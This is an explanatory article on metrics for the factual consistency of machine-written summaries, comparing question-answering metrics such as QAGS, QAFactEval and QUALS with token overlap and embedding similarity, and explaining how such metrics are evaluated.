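# Question-Answering Metrics for Factual Consistency: QUALS Compared with Token Overlap and Embedding Similarity

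## What factual consistency means and how a metric for it is tested

A text is factually consistent with its evidence when the evidence supports everything in it. This matters because language models write fluent summaries and answers that contain details found nowhere in the source documents. A factual-consistency metric takes both texts and returns a score. Metrics based on question answering (QA) generate questions from the text and check the answers against the evidence. QUALS, published by Nan and colleagues in 2021, is one of these. Token F1, BERTScore and cosine similarity instead measure how similar the two texts are.

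*TRUE* (2022), which compares twelve metrics on eleven sets of human-labelled texts, includes a typical failure. A news report describes the death of Phyllis Schlafly, a leading figure in the US conservative movement, at her home in Missouri, aged 92. The machine-written summary reads: "US conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly has died at the age of 87." The summary is the claim, or the statement being checked, and the news report is the evidence. The evidence confirms that Schlafly was a conservative activist and has died, but it contradicts the age. If the summary had added that she died after a long illness, that detail would be unmentioned, because nothing in the report supports or contradicts it. A claim is inconsistent if it contains either a contradicted or an unmentioned detail.

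### Consistency, truth and two kinds of error

The judgment does not depend on Schlafly's real age. If the news report had wrongly printed 87, the summary would be consistent with the report but false. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SummaC*, call a summary accurate but inconsistent if it adds a correct fact that is missing from the source. For example, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, discuss an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. The article never gives the year of the election, but the journalist's own summary and one model's summary both correctly give it as 2016.

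Researchers disagree about whether to tolerate true additions. Maynez and colleagues accept them where they make a better summary, because background knowledge is part of good writing. *TRUE* rejects them because judging whether a claim is true in the world depends on what the judge knows and believes, while anyone can check a claim against a given text. Rejecting all additions excludes few true ones if most are false, and in the human study by Maynez and colleagues over 90% were. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*, cite a finding that seems to conflict with this, that more than half of the unsupported entities (names, places, dates) were true. Part of the gap probably arises because Maynez and colleagues had annotators judge whole summaries, so a single false detail was enough for a summary to count as false. The model that supplied the correct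 "2016", for example, also invented an MP named Zac Goldwin.

Maynez and colleagues also introduced a distinction between intrinsic errors, which misuse material from the evidence, and extrinsic errors, which add material absent from it. *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) illustrates both with a passage about the first Ebola vaccine, which the US drug regulator approved in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. A summary that dates the approval to 2014 makes an intrinsic error, because 2014 is in the passage as the year of the outbreak. A summary that claims China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine makes an extrinsic error, because China is not in the passage. Intrinsic errors are hard to detect by counting shared words, since every word of the claim can come from the evidence.

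Some later papers define the two terms differently. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) calls an error intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if the source doesn't mention it. The two definitions can classify the same error differently. Schlafly's "87" contradicts the evidence, which makes it intrinsic under this definition, but the number comes from outside the evidence, which makes it extrinsic by origin. The paper's own example of an intrinsic error doesn't clearly fit its definition either. The source says that Jenny likes dancing and Bob likes football, and the summary says that Jenny likes football, which could be true because Jenny may like both. Sorting errors by origin avoids having to decide whether the source contradicts them.

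### Likelihoods, embeddings and entailment models

Three tools recur in the design of these metrics. The first is the probability that a language model gives to a text. Such a model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each possible next token a probability that depends on all the tokens before it, including any document placed in front. This is a conditional probability. Suppose a model has the Ebola passage as context and scores the phrase "approved in 2019", with invented numbers:

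| Token | Probability given the passage and the earlier tokens | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| approved | 0.5 | −0.693 |
| in | 0.4 | −0.916 |
| 2019 | 0.9 | −0.105 |

The probability of the whole phrase is the product of its token probabilities, 0.18. Its log-likelihood is the sum of their logarithms, −1.715, and the average per token is −0.572. If the last token were instead "2014", with probability 0.02, the average would fall to −1.840. Each further token adds a negative number to the sum, so without averaging, long texts would tend to score lower than short ones. An average nearer to zero means that the model assigns the tokens higher probabilities in that context.

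Log-likelihood measures how predictable a text is, which is different from whether its source supports it. An unusual wording of a true fact can get a low score, and Maynez and colleagues note that a text inconsistent with its source can still have a reasonable log-likelihood.

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that a neural network computes for a token, a sentence or a longer text. Training places items that occur in similar contexts close together, so the distance between vectors measures how related the items are. In a contextual embedding, the vector for a word also depends on the words around it. Unlike closeness, support is not symmetrical, because a long article can support a short claim that supports little of the article.

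An entailment model addresses that direction explicitly. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and returns probabilities for three labels: the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral. With the evidence as premise and the claim as hypothesis, these labels correspond to supported, contradicted and unmentioned. However, most training data for such models consist of single sentences, and the models can misjudge longer texts. Laban and colleagues give an example with a four-sentence document and a three-sentence summary whose last sentence is unsupported. Given both texts whole, the model assigned a probability of 0.91 to entailment. When they compared the texts sentence by sentence instead, the probability that the unsupported sentence was entailed did not exceed 0.04 for any document sentence.

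### CNN/DailyMail and XSum

Most early studies tested metrics on summaries of news articles from two datasets. One of them, CNN/DailyMail, was originally built for question answering. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) took articles from the two outlets' websites and turned the editors' bullet-point highlights into fill-in-the-blank questions by hiding a name. *Abstractive Text Summarization Using Sequence-to-Sequence RNNs and Beyond* (2016) put the bullets back together as summaries, which gave 286,817 training pairs. The articles average 781 tokens and the summaries 56, according to *Get To The Point* (2017).

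Models trained on this dataset mostly copy from the source text. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) examined one summarizer with a built-in copying mechanism and found that about 85% of its sentences were a source sentence, a continuous piece of one, or one with words deleted. In the editors' own summaries, about 13% of sentences were formed in those ways.

XSum is the harder case. Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, collected 226,711 BBC articles and used the introductory sentence of each as its summary and the rest as the document. About 36% of the words in these summaries do not appear in the document, compared with 17% in both the CNN and Daily Mail datasets. For two-word sequences, the figures are 83% for XSum and about 54% for the other two. When Durmus and colleagues trained summarizers on XSum, no output sentence was copied from a single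 source sentence.

XSum uses a news article's introduction as the summary and the rest as the document. Journalists need not repeat facts from the introduction, so the document often lacks them. In a sample of 500 articles, Maynez and colleagues' annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries, nearly all of it extrinsic. Models trained on such pairs learn to add unsupported details too. Pagnoni and colleagues found factual errors in 92% of model summaries on XSum and 43% on CNN/DailyMail. The most common errors were information from outside the article on XSum, and wrong entities and unclear pronouns on CNN/DailyMail.

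### How researchers score a metric

Testing a metric starts with human labels. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, showed crowd workers an article and one sentence of its summary at a time, and asked whether the sentence was consistent with the article. Three people judged each of 235 CNN/DailyMail summaries and 239 XSum summaries. Each sentence received the majority label, and a summary's human score was the share of its sentences labeled consistent. For XSum, the team first added the reference summary back to the article, because gaps such as missing first names had made errors hard to judge.

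These labels are noisy. Agreement between the annotators was 0.51 on CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 on XSum, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, merged nine labelled datasets and found 100 summaries that had opposite labels in two of them.

Most metrics return a number, so a yes-or-no decision requires a threshold above which a claim counts as supported. For example, if three supported claims score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two unsupported claims score 0.7 and 0.3, a threshold of 0.5 classifies three of the five correctly, and a threshold of 0.35 classifies four. Researchers therefore choose the threshold on labelled development data set aside for this purpose and report results on separate test data, so that the threshold isn't fitted to the test labels.

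Plain accuracy, the share of correct decisions, misleads when one label dominates. In the six datasets that Laban and colleagues brought together, the share of consistent summaries ran from 6.6% to 90.6%. On the last of these, a program that accepts everything is right nine times in ten. Balanced accuracy removes the advantage by averaging the success rates on the two groups:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (supported claims accepted ÷ all supported claims + unsupported claims rejected ÷ all unsupported claims)

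Under balanced accuracy, accepting every claim scores 50%. In the five-claim example, the threshold of 0.35 scores ½ × (3/3 + 1/2), or 75%. The 2024 metric *FIZZ* still takes its threshold from validation data and reports balanced accuracy on the collection that Tang and colleagues assembled.

A threshold that works on one dataset may fail on another. Tang and colleagues found that the best threshold was higher on average for CNN/DailyMail than for XSum, for every metric whose thresholds they analysed. Heavy rewording lowers the scores of even the supported XSum summaries, while on CNN/DailyMail a small departure from the article may signal an error. Accuracy also depends on which systems wrote the summaries. On CNN/DailyMail, balanced accuracy was on average about ten points lower for summaries from BART, PEGASUS and T5 than for those from the oldest systems, whose mistakes were often obvious.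 BART, PEGASUS and T5 were the strongest summarizers in the collection, but they are now several generations old.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a metric ranks a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. The five claims form six such pairs, and the metric orders four of them correctly, so its AUC is 0.67. Filtering claims still requires a threshold, which AUC does not determine.

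Many early papers reported Pearson correlation with human ratings instead. For metric scores x and human scores y,

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) ÷ √[Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the means. It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the points follow a straight line. A respectable value leaves room for many wrong decisions. If supported and unsupported claims are equally common and their scores form two bell curves of equal width, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79, and the best possible threshold still mislabels 28 claims in 100. Correlation across systems is more forgiving still. There, each summarizer contributes one average, errors on single summaries cancel out, and a metric can rank the systems correctly while doing badly on any given text. *TRUE* reports AUC on individual examples for this reason.

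Pooling datasets can produce a correlation even when a metric cannot tell one summary from another within any of them. Pagnoni and colleagues found factual errors in 43% of CNN/DailyMail summaries and 92% of XSum summaries. In a pool with equal numbers from each dataset and these error rates, a metric that gave every CNN/DailyMail summary a 1 and every XSum summary a 0 would correlate at 0.52 with the labels. Its pooled AUC would be 0.78, so AUC has the same problem unless researchers compute it separately for each dataset.

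Pagnoni and colleagues saw this pattern in real scores. For FEQA, the QA-based metric of Durmus and colleagues, the line relating scores to human judgments was steep over the pooled data but almost flat within each combination of summarizer and dataset. Pagnoni and colleagues switched to partial correlation, which first removes the variation that the summarizer and dataset predict by themselves. FEQA's partial correlation with human judgments was 0.00.

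*TRUE* reports results for each dataset separately. On the CNN/DailyMail summaries that Wang and colleagues had labelled, token F1 reached an AUC of 0.638 and BERTScore 0.691. On their XSum summaries, the figures were 0.511 and 0.495, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

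## Metrics that ask questions and compare the answers

A QA-based metric checks each detail of a claim with a question. *QAFactEval* (Fabbri, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which the evidence is "The Knicks beat the Rockets. The fans were excited." and the claim is "The Knicks beat the Bucks." The pipeline selects "the Bucks" from the claim and generates a question that this phrase answers, "Who did the Knicks beat?" A question-answering model, given the evidence, returns "the Rockets". The two answers get a similarity score of 0.20, low enough to mark the claim as inconsistent.

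### The steps and the averaged score

Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2023), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, describe the design that most of these metrics share:

1. **Select answers.** A parser or name tagger picks out spans of the claim, usually names and noun phrases.
2. **Generate questions.** A language model writes a question for each span, with the claim as context.
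3. **Filter.** The answering model tries each question on the claim itself. If it doesn't return the original span, the pipeline drops the question.
4. **Answer from the evidence.** The same model answers the remaining questions from the evidence.
5. **Compare.** A similarity function scores each answer from the evidence against the answer from the claim.

The final score is the average over the questions:

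score(S, D) = (1/n) × Σ sim(A(qᵢ, D), aᵢ)

Here S is the claim, D the evidence, aᵢ a span of the claim, qᵢ the question generated for it, A(qᵢ, D) the model's answer from the evidence, and n the number of questions left after filtering.

The Knicks claim has a second span, "The Knicks". A likely question for it is "Who beat the Bucks?", which has no answer in the evidence because the Bucks are never mentioned there. If the metric gives unanswerable questions a 0, the average is (0.20 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.10. If the model still answers "The Knicks", that question scores 1 and the average rises to 0.60 for the same false claim.

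Wang and colleagues, whose metric is called QAGS, treat the average as an approximation. Their ideal score is the expected similarity of the two answers over every question that the claim could prompt:

E over q ~ p(q | S) of sim(p(a | q, D), p(a | q, S))

where p(q | S) is the probability of a question given the claim, and the other two terms are the probabilities of its possible answers given each text. Nobody can sum over all questions, and a random sample would have to be large to give a stable estimate. QAGS therefore uses the questions that its generator considers most probable and accepts some bias in return.

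### How five metrics fill in the steps

FEQA, by Durmus and colleagues, and QAGS both date from 2020. *QuestEval* (Scialom, Dray and colleagues, 2021) added questions generated from the evidence. *Q²* (Honovich, Choshen and colleagues, 2021) adapted the pipeline to dialogue systems that reply based on a given passage. Fabbri and colleagues tried several options at every step and named the best combination QAFactEval.

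| Metric | Questions come from | Claim's answer | Filter | Unanswerable from the evidence | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QAGS | Claim | Re-derived by the answering model | Drops questions the model cannot answer from the claim | 0 | Token F1 |
| FEQA | Claim | Original span | None described | Counts as a wrong answer | Token F1 |
| QuestEval | Claim and evidence | Original span | Drops questions the model answers wrongly | 0 for the claim's questions | Token F1 for the claim's questions, answerability for the evidence's |
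| Q² | Claim | Original span | Requires an identical answer | 0 | Exact match, then an entailment model, then token F1 |
| QAFactEval | Claim | Original span | Drops unanswerable questions and answers with token F1 below 0.60 | 0 | LERC, a trained comparison model |

The choice of text for the questions determines what a metric measures. Questions from the claim test whether the evidence supports it, while questions from the evidence test whether the claim leaves something out. QuestEval calls these two parts precision and recall. Its precision is the average above with token F1 as the similarity function. Its recall is

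recall = Σ W(q, D) × (1 − P(no answer | q, S)) ÷ Σ W(q, D)

where the sums run over the evidence's questions and P(no answer | q, S) is the probability that the claim doesn't answer question q. The weight W is the estimated importance of the question. A classifier learns it from existing summaries, treating a question as important if the human-written summary answers it. QuestEval's final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

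This makes the combined score a poor test of consistency alone. A short claim that the evidence fully supports could have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, which gives a harmonic mean of 0.33. Fabbri and colleagues object that using questions from the source confuses consistency with relevance. Scialom and colleagues' results support this objection, since precision alone matched human ratings of consistency better than the combined score did.

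The metrics also generate questions differently. QAGS takes ten spans, writes ten questions for each, and keeps the 20 most probable that pass its filter, which takes a lot of computation. Q² writes five per span and keeps the highest-ranked one that passes. FEQA trains its generator on statements paired with questions, so it turns "Sally was born in 1958" into "When was Sally born?" Because this is close to mechanical rewriting, Durmus and colleagues expected it to carry over to new subjects. QAFactEval's generator has the same kind of training. Its questions average about 17 tokens, against about 10 for the alternatives, and reuse most of the claim's wording.

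In QAGS, the answering model answers each question from both the claim and the evidence. If a badly worded question makes it pick a different span of the claim, it may still give the same answer from the evidence, so the comparison remains fair. The other four metrics keep the original span as the expected answer, so all of them except FEQA need the filter to remove questions that don't produce that span as the answer.

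### Questions without an answer

A question about a detail that the evidence doesn't mention should have no answer in the evidence, so the answering model must be able to decline. Most of these metrics use a model trained on SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs that includes unanswerable ones. Scialom and colleagues created more unanswerable questions by pairing questions with paragraphs from other examples.

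A question-answering model that has to answer can make a false claim look supported. Durmus and colleagues quote an article about the world's oldest person, who was born on March 5, 1898, and died shortly after her 117th birthday. A summarizer wrote that she "has died on March 5, 1898". The quoted passage gives no date of death, so a model forced to answer "When did the world's oldest person die?" may pick her birth date, the only date available. That answer matches the claim exactly and scores 1. Fabbri and colleagues score unanswerable questions as 0 because of intrinsic errors like this one.

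The rule makes the metric less accurate when the model wrongly marks a question as unanswerable. In another of the paper's examples, an article says that the rock group Twisted Sister will play two shows in honour of its late drummer, and the summary says "The band will perform two shows." The model marked the question "Who will perform two shows?" as unanswerable, so a correct claim scored 0. Its best guess, "Twisted Sister", would have scored 0.80.

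### Comparing the two answers

Exact match gives 1 if the answers are identical and 0 otherwise. Token F1 is more lenient, taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall over the words that the answers share. "Donald Trump" and "the President of the United States Donald Trump" name the same person, but two of the eight words in the longer answer appear in the shorter one, so precision is 0.25, recall is 1 and token F1 is 0.4. "ACL" and "Association for Computational Linguistics" share no words, so their token F1 is 0.

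Scialom and colleagues avoid this problem in QuestEval's recall by checking only whether the claim contains an answer, however it is worded. They don't do this for precision, because a question can be answerable even when the claim's answer to it is wrong. For example, "Who did the Knicks beat?" can be answered from the evidence, but the claim is still false.

Q² uses an entailment model to recognise answers that have the same meaning but different wording. If the two answers aren't identical, it puts the question before each one and tests whether the answer from the evidence entails the answer from the claim. For example, the premise is "Where were the Red Hot Chili Peppers formed? Los Angeles" and the hypothesis is the same question followed by "LA". Entailment scores 1, contradiction scores 0, and a neutral result is scored by token F1.

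QAFactEval uses LERC, a metric that Chen, Stanovsky and colleagues (2020) introduced in *MOCHA*. They collected human scores from 1 to 5 for about 40,000 answers to questions from six datasets, and trained LERC to predict those scores. LERC is a version of the language model BERT that takes a passage, a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer as input. In one example, the question is what feature two doors have, and the reference answer is "soundproofed". The candidate answer is a full sentence saying that the doors are soundproofed to keep the accused from hearing what is behind them. Word-overlap measures gave it between 0.07 and 0.17 on a scale up to 1, while LERC gave it 4.98 out of 5.

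On datasets left out of its training, LERC had an average correlation of 0.751 with human scores, compared with 0.676 for a model trained on general sentence similarity and 0.450 for BERTScore, which matches each token to its closest counterpart by contextual embedding. Chen and colleagues also wrote 200 pairs of answers that differ in a small but important way, such as "Taylor appreciates Kendall" and "Kendall appreciates Taylor", which cannot be told apart by counting words. LERC scored the better answer higher in 80% of the pairs. However, its training data has a gap that matters for checking figures. In DROP, the dataset that tests numerical reasoning, Chen and colleagues removed every case where both answers were numbers.

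Token F1 and BERTScore are thus often used within QA-based metrics as well as being alternatives to them. QAGS, FEQA and Q² all use token F1 internally, and the version of QuestEval that Kamoi and colleagues tested averages word overlap, BERTScore and answerability. The same papers use whole-text similarity as a baseline, whereas their QA-based metrics compare only the answers. With "the" left out, "Knicks beat Bucks" and "Knicks beat Rockets" share two of three words, so their token F1 is 0.67. The answers "Bucks" and "Rockets" share none and score 0. The question removes the part of the sentence on which both texts agree, which causes much of the misleading similarity.

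### Limits of the design

These metrics test only the spans they select. In three sets of summaries with word-level labels, Kamoi and colleagues found that between 24.5% and 28.9% of the unsupported tokens lay outside names and noun phrases. Verbs and adverbs are typical cases. A question about a neighbouring span can still expose such an error if it includes the unsupported word. Honovich and colleagues give the example of the reply "coffee is very acidic", where the source passage has "slightly acidic". Q² selected "coffee" and generated "What is very acidic?", which can't be answered from the passage. The metric detected the error but gave the score of 0 to "coffee", which is correct.

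If no question passes the filter, Q² has no scores to average. This happened for about 6–8% of the dialogue replies that Honovich and colleagues had selected and labelled, and for about 20% of a random sample, which contained more small talk. In those cases, Q² applies the entailment model to the whole reply and scores a neutral result as 0.5.

Averaging question scores can hide a single error. Fabbri and colleagues extracted more than ten noun phrases per summary. If nine of ten questions score 1 and the tenth scores 0 because of a false date, the summary gets 0.9. A claim containing only that false date gets 0. Both are inconsistent with the source, but a threshold of 0.8 would reject only the claim.

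Errors also accumulate from one step to the next. Wang and colleagues checked 400 questions that QAGS had generated for XSum summaries, together with the answers. The question generator produced nonsense in 8.75% of cases. The answering model gave a wrong answer in 1.75% of cases when using the summary and 32.5% when using the article. In a further 8%, both answers were right but token F1 did not detect that they agreed. For FEQA, Durmus and colleagues checked 100 question-answer pairs and found about 94% of the questions sound. The answering model behaved correctly on 78%, and they attributed 16% to token F1 penalising correct answers that were worded differently. These components date from 2020 and newer models answer far better, but each step still depends on the output of the one before.

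Better models cannot fully solve the problem of vague questions. Kamoi and colleagues discuss a summary about flooding in Cambridgeshire, whose source also reports bad weather in Norfolk and Lincolnshire. "Where was there heavy rain?" has one possible answer in the summary, but the answering model gave "Norfolk and Lincolnshire" when it used the source. "Where has heavy rain caused flash flooding?" produced the right answer. Adding "in the early hours of Friday" made the question unanswerable, because that detail came from the summary and was not in the source. The question generator receives only the claim, so it cannot check which details are safe to include.

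Longer questions often work better, even when they are awkward. In an example from Fabbri and colleagues, a summary says that the football pundit Paul Merson is unhappy with Andros Townsend's call-up to the England squad. The fluent question "What is Paul Merson not happy with?" produced the answer "he shouldn't have been in the squad", which scored 0.30. QAFactEval's longer, barely grammatical question, "What is Paul Merson not happy with to the England squad last week?", produced "Townsend's call-up", which scored 1.00.

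Some questions have several correct answers, but a pipeline that keeps one answer per text cannot record that two different answers can both be true. Wang and colleagues' examples include a summary about mummified ibises with the question "Where were the birds found?" The article's answer was "six separate catacombs" and the summary's was "ancient Egypt". Both are correct, but they share no words. In a chat about colours, a system replied that purple was its favourite colour and lay between red and blue. Q² generated the question "What is purple?" and took "my favorite color" as the expected answer, which the source passage could not give.

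### One prompted model for every step

*QFS-Composer* (2026), on summarization for languages with few resources, still presents the older QAGS and QuestEval as evaluation frameworks. Other recent work replaces their specially trained components with a general language model that follows written instructions. *PlainQAFact* (2025), a metric for plain-language summaries of medical research, does this in part of its pipeline, prompting GPT-4o or Llama 3.1 to extract the candidate answers, following QAFactEval's description of the task.

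*Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) has a language model write yes/no questions about each summary. The answers are easy to compare because a "yes" from one text and a "no" from the other indicates an inconsistency. When the prompt included specific example questions, the model often copied them even if they had nothing to do with the summary, so the examples were replaced with generic placeholders.

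Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, rebuilt the whole pipeline with one prompted model in October 2025. Their metric looks for omissions. It measures how much of the relevant content of a set of background texts appears in a response, so it corresponds to QuestEval's recall. The model works through four prompts:

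1. It writes questions about the facts in the response and in each background text.
2. It merges duplicates, rewrites questions that are too specific, and rates each from 1 to 5 for relevance to the user's query. The pipeline drops those below 3.5.
3. It answers each question from every text separately. A text may give several answers or none, and each answer gets a confidence from 1 to 5. The pipeline drops answers below 2.
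4. It compares answers to the same question and labels each pair as equivalent, contradictory, neutral, or one implying the other.

An answer from the background texts counts as covered if an answer from the response implies it. The score is

comprehensiveness = covered answers ÷ (covered answers + missing answers)

This formula counts only answers from the background texts, so it leaves out any detail that the response invents. Testing for unsupported claims would require calculating the share of the response's answers that the evidence implies.

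Steps 3 and 4 address two weaknesses of the older metrics. In one example from the answering prompt, a text gives a musician's birthday as June 24 but mentions fringe sources for June 23. The model should return both dates, with a confidence of 4 for June 24 and 2 for June 23. The neutral label covers answers that differ but can both be true, such as "the catacombs" and "ancient Egypt".

Choosing the questions remains difficult. One test case asks whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. The two background texts give opposite answers, and the response gives only "yes". The pipeline correctly marked "yes" as covered and "no" as missing. But it also kept a nearly identical question about "compatibility and support status", which added two missing answers, and an irrelevant question about Windows 11. If the two matching Windows 11 answers are counted as one, the score is 1/5.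 Dejl and colleagues also tested an end-to-end method, in which the model processes everything at once and lists the covered and missing facts. This method found one covered fact and two missing ones, a score of 1/3.

They compared the two methods, and a third based on entailment between single statements, using five open-weight models. The test data were two collections of contradictory texts, with each response labelled by the texts it reflects. They measured how often a metric's score matched that label. For instance, a response that uses one of two conflicting passages should score above 0 and below 1.

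| | Question-based | End-to-end | Entailment-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average match with the labels | 0.81 | 0.85 | Lower than both with every model |
| Standard deviation across the five models | 0.009 | 0.044 | – |
| Outputs without any error, in a manual check of 50 cases | 66% | 88% | 48% |

The question-based method's best result was less accurate than the end-to-end method's, but its accuracy depended much less on the choice of model. On one of the two collections, ConflictBank, it beat the end-to-end method with three of the five models. Dejl and colleagues read a sample of those results and found that the end-to-end method sometimes failed to match equivalent facts in long texts because the wording differed. The question-based method avoided this by asking the same question of both texts. Stronger models have appeared since and may have changed how the two methods compare.

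In the manual check, the question-based method made most of its errors while writing and refining the questions, when it left out relevant facts or counted the same fact twice. Comparing the answers caused fewer errors.

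## How QUALS scores question-answer pairs by likelihood

QUALS (question answering with language model score for summarization) takes question-answer pairs that a language model generated from the claim and measures how much less probable they become when the same model has the evidence as context instead of the claim. QAGS also generates questions from the claim, but it compares two answers to each question, which QUALS does not do. *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization via Question Answering* (Nan, dos Santos and colleagues, 2021) introduced QUALS to score summaries while training a summarizer, because QAGS was too slow for that.

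### QAGen, the model behind the score

QUALS replaces the name and phrase tagger, question generator and answering model in QAGS with a single model, QAGen. Shakeri, dos Santos and colleagues (2020) originally developed QAGen in *End-to-End Synthetic Data Generation for Domain Adaptation of Question Answering Systems* to produce training data for question-answering systems in subjects such as medicine, where few human-written questions exist.

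QAGen has two parts. An encoder reads a passage and represents it as vectors. A decoder uses these to write a question one token at a time, then a separator, then the answer. During training, the model sees passages with questions and answers written by people, and training adjusts it to minimise

−Σ log p(q, a | c)

where c is a passage, q a question about it and a the correct answer. Because the question comes first, the probability of a pair splits into two factors:

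p(q, a | c) = p(q | c) × p(a | c, q)

The first factor is the probability that someone would ask this question about the passage, which depends on what the text prompts people to ask about. The second is the probability of the answer given the question, which is close to what an answering model computes.

For QUALS, Nan and colleagues built QAGen from BART-large, a language model with about 406 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on SQuAD and on NewsQA, whose questions are about CNN articles. The published code, Amazon Science's *Improving Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, uses version 1.1 of SQuAD, in which every question has an answer in its passage. QAGen therefore wasn't trained to mark questions as unanswerable. QUALS doesn't need that ability, because a detail missing from the evidence should get a low probability.

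Shakeri and colleagues had already used likelihood to judge generated pairs. They wrote ten pairs per passage and kept the five whose answers had the highest log-likelihood. For a passage about the population of the United States, a two-step version of the model gave these scores, each the sum over the answer's tokens:

| Question | Generated answer | Log-likelihood of the answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
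| What is the population of the United States? | 327,589,916 | −0.014 | Yes |
| How much of the US population is urbanized? | 81 % | −0.138 | Yes |
| What two cities have the highest populations in America? | California and Texas | −0.181 | No |
| What country is considered the most populous? | third | −1.859 | No |

The last pair stands out, but the wrong answer about cities scores almost as well as the correct one about urbanization. Shakeri and colleagues saw the same pattern when they sorted a larger set of generated pairs by score and averaged them in groups of 200. The generated answers in higher-scoring groups agreed more closely with those of a separate answering model, but the score was noisy for single pairs. A threshold strict enough to keep only pairs with full agreement would have discarded the vast majority.

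### The algorithm and the formula

QUALS scores a claim in four steps:

1. QAGen reads the claim and writes 60 question-answer pairs.
2. A filter drops every pair whose answer does not appear in the claim. If several pairs share an answer, it keeps only the one with the highest likelihood given the claim.
3. QAGen reads the evidence and computes the likelihood of the remaining pairs. It writes nothing new in this step.
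4. For each pair, the metric subtracts the log-likelihood given the claim from the log-likelihood given the evidence. The average of these differences is the score.

The first step uses diverse beam search, which divides the candidates into groups and penalises a group for choosing the same tokens as earlier groups. QUALS uses 60 groups with one candidate each and a penalty strength of 0.5. Ordinary beam search extends a fixed number of the most probable partial sequences at each step and often produces near-copies. When Shakeri and colleagues applied it to the passage about the US population, all five question-answer pairs had the population figure as their answer.

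In one example, Nan and colleagues list ten question-answer pairs that QAGen wrote from a summary. The summary reports that Lee Clark, the new boss of the football club Bury, has given the former Sunderland striker Rob Wilson a two-year contract as first-team manager. All ten answers appear in the summary, so all ten pairs pass the filter's first test. Two pairs have the answer "Rob Wilson", one asking who the Sunderland striker is and the other who the new manager of Bury is, and the filter keeps only the more likely pair. The remaining nine include "How long is the contract that Rob Wilson has?" with the answer "two-year", and "When did Lee Clark confirm the appointment of Rob Wilson?" with the answer "two-year contract". The second of these makes no sense, but the filter does not check whether an answer fits its question. It also treats "two-year" and "two-year contract" as different answers,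 so a single detail can count twice.

The log-likelihood of a pair given a text c is an average over all its tokens:

LL_c(q, a) = [Σ log p(qᵢ | c, earlier question tokens) + Σ log p(aᵢ | c, q, earlier answer tokens)] ÷ (N_q + N_a)

where N_q and N_a are the numbers of tokens in the question and the answer. With M pairs left after filtering, the score is

QUALS = (1/M) × Σ [LL_doc(q, a) − LL_summ(q, a)]

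Here "doc" is the evidence and "summ" is the claim. A pair scores 0 if its average log-likelihood is the same given either text. A negative score means the pair is less likely given the evidence than given the claim.

Nan and colleagues give two reasons for subtracting the log-likelihood given the claim. One is that a pair can be unlikely given the evidence because the pair itself is strange. Suppose two pairs have a log-likelihood of −2.0 given the evidence. The first is badly worded and also has a low log-likelihood given the claim, −1.9, so it scores −0.1. The second is natural and has a log-likelihood of −0.3 given the claim, so it scores −1.7. Only the second score suggests that the evidence lacks something the claim contains. The nonsensical pair about the date of Wilson's appointment should likewise be fairly unlikely given either text, so its effect on the overall score should be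 limited.

The other reason is that documents differ in style, vocabulary and topic, all of which affect how predictable questions about a text are, whether or not a summary of it is correct. A summary usually shares these features with its source, so subtraction should cancel much of their effect. It cannot cancel the effect of features that the two texts don't share, most obviously length.

This approach also penalizes differences in wording less than token F1 does. Wang and colleagues' ideal score for QAGS compares all possible answers with their probabilities, but QAGS itself keeps only the best answer from each text. QUALS keeps a probability, although only for the claim's own answer. Suppose the claim's answer is "Donald Trump" and the evidence says "the president". Token F1 for these two answers is 0, but QAGen may still give "Donald Trump" some probability. Nan and colleagues suggest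 that likelihoods are "softer than F1" for this reason. The probability of "Donald Trump" is still reduced, because the evidence's own wording takes up some of the total.

### The AirAsia example

Nan and colleagues illustrate the metric with a machine-written summary in which the crash of "AirAsia flight 4U 9525" is the most recent of several aviation disasters. The source article describes the AirAsia crash but gives no flight number. Flight 4U 9525 was the Germanwings plane that crashed in the French Alps, and that number appeared in several of the summarizer's training examples.

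QAGen wrote these two pairs from the summary:

| Question | Answer | Score of the pair | Ratio of probabilities per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the name of the flight that crashed? | 4U 9525 | −2.615 | 0.07 |
| Which airlines flight crashed? | AirAsia | −0.054 | 0.95 |

The last column is the exponential of the score. Because the score is a difference between average log probabilities, its exponential is the geometric mean probability of the pair's tokens given the article, divided by the same mean given the summary. The tokens are on average 7% as probable given the article as given the summary for the first pair, and 95% as probable for the second. If these were the only two pairs, the summary would score (−2.615 − 0.054) ÷ 2 = −1.33, or a ratio of 0.26.

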